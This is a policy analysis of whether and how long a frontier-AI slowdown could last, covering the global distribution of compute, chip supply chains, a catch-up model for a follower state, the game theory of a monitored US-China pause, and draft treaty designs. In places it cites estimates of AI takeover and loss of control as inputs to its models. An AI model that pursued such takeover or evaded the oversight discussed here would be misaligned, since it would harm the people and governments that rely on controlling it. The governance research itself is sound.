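Finland and its neighbours left the landmine treaty because of one hostile country that had never joined. A government considering a slowdown of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also has to consider who would continue. For now, only American and Chinese companies train models at or near the frontier, and they depend on a handful of other countries for chips. Perhaps ten more countries could train such models within several years, and more could if training became cheaper.

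### Where the chips are and who owns them

Training a frontier model takes many linked chips, so a country's compute, or processing power, is a rough measure of its ability to build one. In late 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for middle-sized countries to build models together. These shares come from a list of known supercomputers. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as a minimum because the data cover only verified systems.

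Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives newer figures from customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are weaker types. China's lower share in the newer data may be due only to the change in method.

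About 18 percent of compute is therefore elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022). If that is right, the rest of the world has about three million, which is more than China has but is spread over many countries.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips. Companies build data centres abroad and rent computing power to foreigners over the internet, so a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out.

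Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found the same split across the whole industry. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. An American halt would reach American companies' data centres in Europe and the Gulf if the law bound those companies everywhere, but would let them carry on abroad if it covered only American soil.

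Many of the largest projects outside the United States, China and Europe are still only announcements. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists 5 gigawatts of planned AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada and 2.5 in Brazil. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Together these plans exceed the 21 gigawatts forecast for all of Europe by 2031, although projects this large are more likely to fail in these countries than in the United States or Europe. The Emirates have the best prospects, and they and the United States lead the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of places to build data centres, which gives more weight to how quickly a site can get power than to the price of that power.

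### Who trains the best models

By Epoch AI's measure, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the Chinese lag at six to nine months, close to Epoch AI's average of seven. The gap looks smaller in test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models. Both can be right, because leading models often get similar scores on the same tests.

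In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Across 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

Chinese companies develop AI with much less compute than American ones. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined (Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026). In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. But rival companies divide up the American total, so a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this might make its research only 1.9 times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing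 returns. The Chinese government could narrow the gap by making its companies pool their chips.

No third country is close to the United States and China in frontier AI. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch AI data, counts 104 notable American language models in 2025, 62 Chinese, nine South Korean, six European and two British. According to Poleg, the two leading countries also account for nearly all the computing power used to train the notable models in Epoch AI's database.

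### The chip supply chain

A country that wants to join them needs chips, and very few countries can make the best ones.

| Step | Who leads | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States (Nvidia, Google, Amazon) | Huawei's best AI chip has about half the power of an H100 |
| Lithography, which prints the circuits | Netherlands (ASML) | No advanced machines of its own likely before 2030 |
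| Fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, fits half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) | Too little, which limits Huawei's output |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Taiwan (TSMC) | Huawei depends on better packaging for most of its planned gains to 2028 |

TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. China can't easily replace it, because American export controls keep out the most advanced lithography machines. Chinese factories still depend on older types of foreign equipment, mostly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Index.vn's *China’s imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, which summarizes Nikkei Asia's reporting, reports that direct American sales of chipmaking equipment to China fell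 by more than 34 percent to about $2 billion. Yet three American manufacturers earned nearly $19 billion from Chinese customers in their 2025 financial year, presumably because they also ship from factories in other countries.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. About 510,000 of Huawei's chips need foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and half of its chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

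Even so, Huawei's chips from this one year, at 880,000 H100-equivalents, would provide about three quarters as much compute as the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent as much as Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million. China could probably go on training large models without foreign chips, but it would have much less compute left for experiments and for serving customers. It would also have to get used to worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that developers trained more than 90 percent of notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.

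### Could the middle powers do it?

Abecassis and colleagues think no middle-sized country could sustain a frontier AI programme alone without a wartime economy. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of linked chips will cost $20.6 billion. In October 2025, known supercomputers in the G7 countries other than the United States (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) had the combined computing power of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China's.

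Their answer is to pool resources. The European Union plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, which would give the group several times its current capacity. Abecassis and colleagues think this kind of capacity would likely be enough for frontier models in the next few years, but they say keeping up afterwards would probably take far more money. The chips would also be mostly American designs, so the US government could block their sale.

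They are more hopeful about finding researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. That count includes people who moved to California long ago, and the plan depends on persuading many of them to return home.

The countries that might take part have different strengths. South Korea is perhaps the best placed, since it makes the memory chips that all AI developers need and already trains more notable models than any European country. France has Mistral, whose models come fairly close to the frontier for less money. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. Japan makes chip equipment, while Canada and Israel have strong researchers but much smaller economies. The Emirates have money, land and electricity but must import their chips and many of their engineers.

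### How restricted work could move

An American company that had to stop work at home could look for a data centre abroad. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million, so a company should be willing to pay double the American price of electricity to open a year sooner. The fastest plan for a gigawatt site takes 12 months, and builders have finished a smaller frontier facility in about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

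Chinese developers already use computing power abroad. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American chips in foreign data centres running Chinese models. New American rules seem to be cutting into this trade. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips have fallen and that Asian operators are seeking American customers instead.

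Researchers could move too. They mostly move to the United States now, and Wang says that many Chinese researchers go there for the pay, the colleagues and the compute. An American halt would remove the attraction of compute for anyone who wanted to work at the frontier. Nobody knows how many would leave. American stem cell scientists mostly stayed after 2001, but they could still do the work at home with private money.

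Finished models are easier to move between countries than people. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Parrack warns that distillation, or theft of a model's parameters, could wipe out much or all of the American lead overnight. No comparable figure shows how much Chinese developers have gained from either. All these routes depend on models that somebody has already built, so a halt would gradually close them.

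Smuggling is the best-measured channel. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Customs data suggest Malaysia is one likely route. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China have a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts, about nine times that of the Horinger site.

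Export controls make banned chips expensive in China. Nvidia B300 servers sell openly there for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Legal sales could matter even more than smuggling. If the United States allowed the export of three million H200s, a more powerful version of the H100, China would gain more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

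### Three groups of countries

| Could reach the frontier | Countries | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Within about a year | United States, China | For China, chips |
| Within several years | South Korea, Japan, France, Britain and the Emirates at great expense; Canada, Germany and Israel more plausibly in a joint effort; perhaps India and Saudi Arabia | Money, chips and experienced staff |
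| Mainly suppliers or hosts | Taiwan and the Netherlands as suppliers; Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil as hosts | Few frontier developers of their own |

Placing countries in the second and third rows is partly guesswork, because none of them has tried to match the leaders with its full resources. A country could also move up a row. If an American laboratory relocated its staff to London or Abu Dhabi and could rent enough chips, Britain or the Emirates would be at the frontier within months. Only the countries in the first row count as capable for a one-year pause, but those in the second row probably do too if the pause lasts ten years.

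Better algorithms would let more countries build frontier AI, especially during a halt. While the race continues, the rising cost of the leading training run shuts most countries out. During a halt, the frontier would stay where it is, and the cost of matching it would fall as methods improved. Suppose training a model like today's best costs $1.1 billion, as Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2026, and better methods cut that cost by two thirds each year. It would cost about $370 million after one year, $120 million after two and $40 million after three.

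The two-thirds rate is only an illustration, but researchers are finding savings of this sort. Chan describes how the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot redesigned the most computationally demanding parts of their models to use less computing and memory. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, gets comparable results on several tests, and Stanford HAI credits careful selection of its training data. Matching a model on several tests is easier than matching everything it can do, and the cost of a final training run doesn't include the experiments before it. Still, at $40 million a run, dozens of governments could afford to try, and they would need so few chips that export controls might not stop them.

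## How long would an AI slowdown last with only one or two countries in it?

For now, a slowdown depends mainly on the United States and China, though dozens of governments may one day be able to afford a frontier model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt that could last decades, so both estimates support their case.

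Catching up here means reaching the level where the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer it would take anyone to get from there to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

It also matters which countries pause. If China stopped alone, the frontier would keep moving, because American companies set it. A pause by the United States and Britain would last no longer than one by the United States alone, because China would carry on.

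### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

In Gan's worked example, the same six-month lead lasts twelve months because the follower runs out of discoveries to copy.

Let *G* be the gap in capability between the two. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, *a*, each month. Copying the leader closes a fixed share, *δ*, of whatever gap remains. Once the leader halts:

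monthly fall in the gap = *a* + *δG*

If the gap is *G*₀ at the moment of the halt, then *t* months later it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

The gap reaches zero when e^(*δt*) equals 1 + *δG*₀/*a*. The last term, *δG*₀/*a*, is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. Gan calls it *u*, so

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

A lead in the ordinary sense is the time the follower would need if it kept its original speed, *a* + *δG*₀. That works out as *u*/(*δ*(1 + *u*)), and therefore

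catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

If *u* is 3.9, this ratio is 4.9 × 1.59 ÷ 3.9, or about 2, so a six-month lead gives twelve months.

For example, suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower starts by closing 16.6 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.2 from copying. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but copying slows as the gap shrinks, so after six months it still has 31 points to go and is closing only 7.5 a month. By the twelfth month it has almost nothing left to copy and is closing only about 3.4 points a month through its own research.

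The six-month estimate in effect assumes that *u* is zero, so the follower never slows down. If half of the follower's progress came from copying (*u* = 1), a six-month lead would last 8.3 months.

Gan's figures of six and twelve months come from *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. The paper puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan calculated that, for this estimate to hold, copying would have to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

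A year may be too long. Gan's numbers make the follower's own research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, which would raise that figure to 11 percent. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a ninth of the compute would do research a third as fast. For followers of roughly that strength, Gan finds catch-up times between 7.6 and 9.1 months.

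### Would the lead be shorter, or would China stop too?

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals of compute are the wrong measure, because China only needs to gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans. At the time, the largest American cluster had about 100,000 chips. Colossus 2 now has the computing power of nearly 1.2 million H100s, so a Chinese laboratory would need far more chips to match it. If the Chinese government pools its companies' chips, though, the argument is still a reason to doubt that an American lead would last long.

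The AI Futures Project thinks the risk of theft is a reason to slow down, because American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government. If companies slowed their research and improved their security in the meantime, the United States might have a larger lead once AI became superhuman.

American officials have mostly assumed that China would not stop. Center for American Progress (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, saying in September 2026 that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow, since its government also wants AI development to be safe. In the earlier cases of renunciation, the countries that went first gave up little. The United States would give up far more by halting, which might make a halt more convincing to Beijing but also makes it less likely.

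Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that China would slow down to some extent even if it chose not to. In the 100-point example, the follower's speed falls by 80 percent over the year. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

A halt could also delay dangerous AI for longer than it preserves the American lead. In Gan's model, the leader halts when AI can do all the programming in AI research. At full speed, it would reach AI that surpasses top human experts in every field 18 months later. If the leader never restarted, the follower would catch up at month 12 and continue alone at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Under Gan's equations, it would reach the same milestone at about month 48, a delay of two and a half years. If the follower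 copied nothing, the delay would be only six months. Few governments would accept losing the lead to gain this time, so in practice a halt would probably last no longer than the catch-up time.

### What a year alone would achieve

In Gan's model, two countries racing at full speed have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI. The chance falls to 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year while safety research continues, and to 27 percent if both pause for a year.

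The two results are nearly equal partly because Gan assumes the follower poses no risk until it reaches the level at which the leader halted, so it can work through the whole year without endangering anyone. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, since nobody overtakes. The risk falls to 7 percent after two years and 2.3 percent after three.

The starting risk comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that AI built at full speed would have a 75 percent chance of taking over. The results also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. Without this assumption, the risk is 99 percent in a race, 94 percent after a one-year pause by the leader and 79 percent after a two-year joint pause.

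Slowing down can be worse than doing nothing if the rival keeps racing. Gan tested a monthly cap on the risk the leader may take, which the leader meets by slowing its research. The cap lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe, ignoring the follower, from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the world's total risk from 80 to 97 percent. A rule that AI research may use only models that are some months old raises the total risk to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most at the end, so the follower nearly catches up when the models are most dangerous. Reserving a fixed 25 percent of compute for safety research and allowing only 5 percent for making models more capable spreads the delay out and lowers the total risk to 41 percent.

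The AI Futures Project prefers a risk ceiling because time is most valuable late in AI development, when capable AI can help with safety research. It would also loosen the ceiling if China sped up, but the ceiling in Gan's simulation doesn't adjust this way. Gan's result therefore counts more against a rigid ceiling than against the project's proposal. It does show that a rule can look good in a test with one country but do harm when a second is added.

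How much an extra year would help depends on how much time safety research needs. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and favoured slower development with better safeguards. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads the essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

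### When two countries pause together

If both countries pause, there is no follower to catch up, but either country could cheat. In Gan's model, surviving is worth 1 to each country and controlling the technology is worth 4, which they split equally if both advance or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90 percent chance of getting 3 (1 for surviving and 2 for half the value of control), so its expected payoff after subtracting 0.2 is 2.5.

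| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A country that pauses gets** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **A country that advances gets** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so without monitoring both advance and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring can change this if it catches a cheat in time for the other country to restart, which returns both to the race and its payoff of 1.0. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*. This is less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement if *p* is above 32 percent. If the other country has twelve months to respond, inspectors need to find a secret programme within 31 months on average. Monitoring at that level removes the incentive to cheat but gives little protection against a government that cheats anyway, because 68 percent of such attempts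 would succeed.

Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement, so it is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each no more than 1.5. Better monitoring costs more, and at Gan's baseline cost the agreement requires a response time of at least 6.89 months.

The response time shrinks during the pause, an effect Gan calls the agreement's clock. Companies keep installing chips, and in the model the total doubles every six months. A country that began cheating in the second year would have much more compute than if it had started on the first day, so it would need less time to reach the halted frontier, even though the gap between the countries hadn't changed.

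| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need. They begin to prefer racing at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they could cooperate until at least month 31.8. By then the three-year pause in the example would have so little time left that a country that cheated could not catch up before it ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never sign. Either a two-month delay in restarting or compute that doubled every three months would end cooperation earlier, at month 10.9.

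The two countries can prolong the pause by agreeing to do the same safety research, which makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, this extends cooperation to month 25.5. Limiting the growth of compute would also help. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, would have the parties destroy any data centres built after the deal if the deal broke down.

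### How fragile the nineteen months are

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The results also depend heavily on how similar the countries are. The agreement lasts 8 months if the follower's own research is 27 percent as fast as the leader's, and 2.5 months if it is 42 percent as fast. Parrack's estimate of national compute implies a speed between these. A follower with as much compute as the leader but still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start at the baseline monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost.

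A greater danger doesn't necessarily make the agreement easier to keep. When Gan replaced the invented risks with the much higher ones from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement failed at the start. A race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart it, and the follower would know this. The threat to restart became believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and time had run out by month 10.4.

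All these results assume that a country reaches the frontier mainly by using more compute on known methods. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it during a pause could let a small secret project catch up with little warning. The game also leaves out every other country.

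### Could a secret project keep up?

If a government hid some chips from inspectors, the agreement would last only as long as the hidden project stayed behind. The AI Futures Project argues that this could be a long time. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and says a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, the group expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and calculates that a country using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

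The 1.5 percent figure may be too low. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China is already about 1.7 percent of Stanford HAI's world total, and its middle estimate is nearly 4 percent. An agreement would give inspectors powers that investigators lack today, but a government that knew where the smuggled chips were could help hide them.

Even 1.5 percent would be about 257,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the power of Colossus 2. If algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, within about 17 months those chips would be able to do what Colossus 2 can do today. This doesn't contradict the estimate of a decade, because matching today's frontier is much easier than gaining a decisive advantage over rivals who are also improving. But a frozen frontier would be more exposed to a secret project than a slowly advancing one. Plan A allows slow progress, but it also makes companies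 publish their AI research, which a secret project could read. *Additional research for plan a* describes its modelling of covert projects as a best guess. It also reports Tom Davidson's objection that the plan would pile up "dry tinder", meaning compute that companies could quickly turn to a race if the agreement collapsed.

### Duration by number of members

| Countries that slow down | How long it might last | What would end it |
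|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 to 12 months | A Chinese company draws level |
| United States and China | About two years, or less if monitoring is poor | Another country catches up, or one of the two cheats |
| Those two and the chip suppliers | Perhaps 2.5 to 7 years | Outsiders train strong models on chips they already own |
| Nearly every capable state | A decade or more | Hidden chips, cheaper training or a political quarrel |

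The two-year figure in the second row comes from Scher and colleagues and concerns outsiders, while Gan's 19-month figure concerns cheating between the two members. The two figures are similar by coincidence, and whichever problem came first would end the slowdown.

A slowdown would last much longer if chip suppliers joined, because outsiders could not then add to their computing power. The known supercomputers of the G7 countries other than the United States together have about a fifteenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Suppose matching today's best model takes a cluster as large as Colossus 2. If the computation needed keeps falling to a third each year, those supercomputers would be enough after about two and a half years. If progress were three times slower because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing new methods, it would take about seven years. These figures are rough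 because a country can also train for longer on fewer chips.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the United States and China wouldn't strictly need anyone else, because no other country can do much with AI. But under the plan it describes, the two would control where every chip factory sends its output, including those in Taiwan. This amounts to an agreement with the chip suppliers, and the slowdown would be much shorter if they refused. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a different group, made up of China and the members of NATO. That group includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so outsiders would still make most of the world's advanced chips. The paper recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice so that they could stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips.

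If nearly every capable state joined the agreement, nobody could openly catch up, and the AI Futures Project thinks such agreements could gain years and potentially decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, better chips and algorithms will bring dangerous training within reach of university-sized machines within a few decades, and inspectors could not then find every machine. Politics might end the agreement sooner. The American and Russian treaties limiting long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

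Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs, because otherwise the smallest amount of hardware that inspectors had to watch would fall by two-thirds every year. They also considered closing the data centres and the factories that supply them. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI they already use, so Scher and colleagues proposed monitoring the chips instead.

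## What would bring other countries into an AI slowdown, and has it begun?

An agreement that lets existing AI chips keep running has to keep new ones away from countries that refuse inspection. In most proposals, the main reason to join is that only members could buy advanced chips. The proposals differ on who should start and on what members should do if a country still refuses to join.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

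In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China form an executive council, which can later add countries with significant power or leverage over AI. Members ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is well below the compute used to train today's frontier models. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

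Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Colossus 2, with nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, would pass the upper limit in 14 minutes. Inspectors could therefore tolerate small clusters, but at large sites they would have to count the chips and monitor what they were doing.

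Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to attract nearly every other country through their influence alone. If that fails, members can offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that still refuses would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If it works towards superintelligence, members may disrupt the project by other means.

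Another draft from the same institute, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would let only parties own or make AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. It would also give smaller countries more of a say, through a 15-seat council with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by all the parties. Each member would have one vote and a majority could order a short-notice inspection, so no permanent member could block an inspection alone, the way it can block a complaint about biological weapons.

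### Plan A and the Secure Chips Agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, also starts with those two governments. The deal then widens to countries that have major AI programmes or control part of the chip supply chain. Auditors would check that new chips go only to declared data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten, so a country that refused inspection would get no new chips.

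Countries that joined Plan A would give up less than countries that joined a halt, because AI would keep improving under supervision until superintelligence arrived in 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, describes economic growth that still roughly doubles every year. It also describes only 8 percent of Americans having paid work by the mid-2030s, which some governments might see as a reason to stay out.

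*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is an incomplete deal. The plan explains in detail how the two governments would see each other's computing power and how each could destroy the other's, but it gives almost no procedure for making decisions. Countries such as South Korea or the Netherlands would be signing up without knowing what they could vote on.

The policy researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in 2025, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It builds on existing export controls, so it could begin without a deal between the US and China. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI, much as the nuclear treaty offers peaceful technology to countries that accept inspectors. Countries would have to regulate frontier AI but not halt it, so they would give up less by joining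 than they would under a halt, but the agreement would also slow AI less.

| Design | Who starts | What joining brings | What happens to a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | United States and China | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Export controls, sanctions, then disruption |
| Plan A | United States and China, then AI powers and chip suppliers | New chips and supervised progress | No new chips |
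| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries that already control chip exports | The right to import advanced chips | No chip imports |

### Would access to chips be enough?

Refusing chips to countries outside the agreement resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban, which outsiders believed members would enforce because members had their own reason to do so. Refusing chips could work quickly. If only the United States and China joined, and they kept a year of Nvidia's output at the 2026 rate for themselves, the other countries' share of the world's AI compute would fall from about 18 percent to between 7 and 8 percent.

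This pressure is strongest on countries that make no chips and have no frontier laboratory, such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia, which would give up little by joining. It is weakest on China, which makes chips of its own. The suppliers would also have to keep acting together, and a rich, friendly country that stayed out could ask for an exemption like the one the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India.

Chips can reward members only if members will sell them to each other, and the United States doesn't want to sell its best chips to China. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that Washington should reject any deal that eased export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and that a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable. At their first talks on AI, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the controls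 lifted. Beijing may reasonably ask what it would gain from an agreement that didn't offer it the main benefit of membership.

### Would authoritarian states keep going?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that authoritarian countries would continue even if democracies slowed down, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could make them stop. Amodei preferred to deny them chips. Anthropic argued in May that democracies should keep their lead. The American government makes a similar case. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November that a lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

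Scher and colleagues reply that neither country would have to trust the other, because both would stop together and check each other's chips. The Soviet record partly supports them. Moscow cheated on the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors, but helped Washington enforce the nuclear treaty when it suited both. An American lead, the alternative to stopping together, helps if the main worry is what China would do with powerful AI. But if the main worry is losing control of the AI itself, a lead of several months only determines who loses control first, unless the leader uses the time to make AI safer.

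Checking compliance might be harder than the plans assume. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies, but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger legal institutions but can't direct companies as quickly, so Plan A in effect assumes each country has the other's strengths. Secretive governments have accepted intrusive inspection before, though. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union let American inspectors monitor the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock. That inspection covered one kind of object at a known site, which is closer to counting chips in a declared data centre than to general openness.

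### Threats, power and secrets

Attacking a holdout's data centres could start a war. The annotated treaty draft compares an outsider building superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and it includes a dispute process meant to avoid unnecessary attacks. Governments that share this fear would have good reason to carry out a threat to attack, but a government that doesn't share it would see the attack as plain aggression. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, some Iranian officials argued for building a bomb, and a holdout might respond similarly. Force would also be hardest to use against Britain, France and India, which have nuclear weapons and are among the countries most able to build frontier AI later.

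The mutual threat in Plan A is less likely to cause a war because both governments accept it in advance. An outsider would have no such understanding with either of them.

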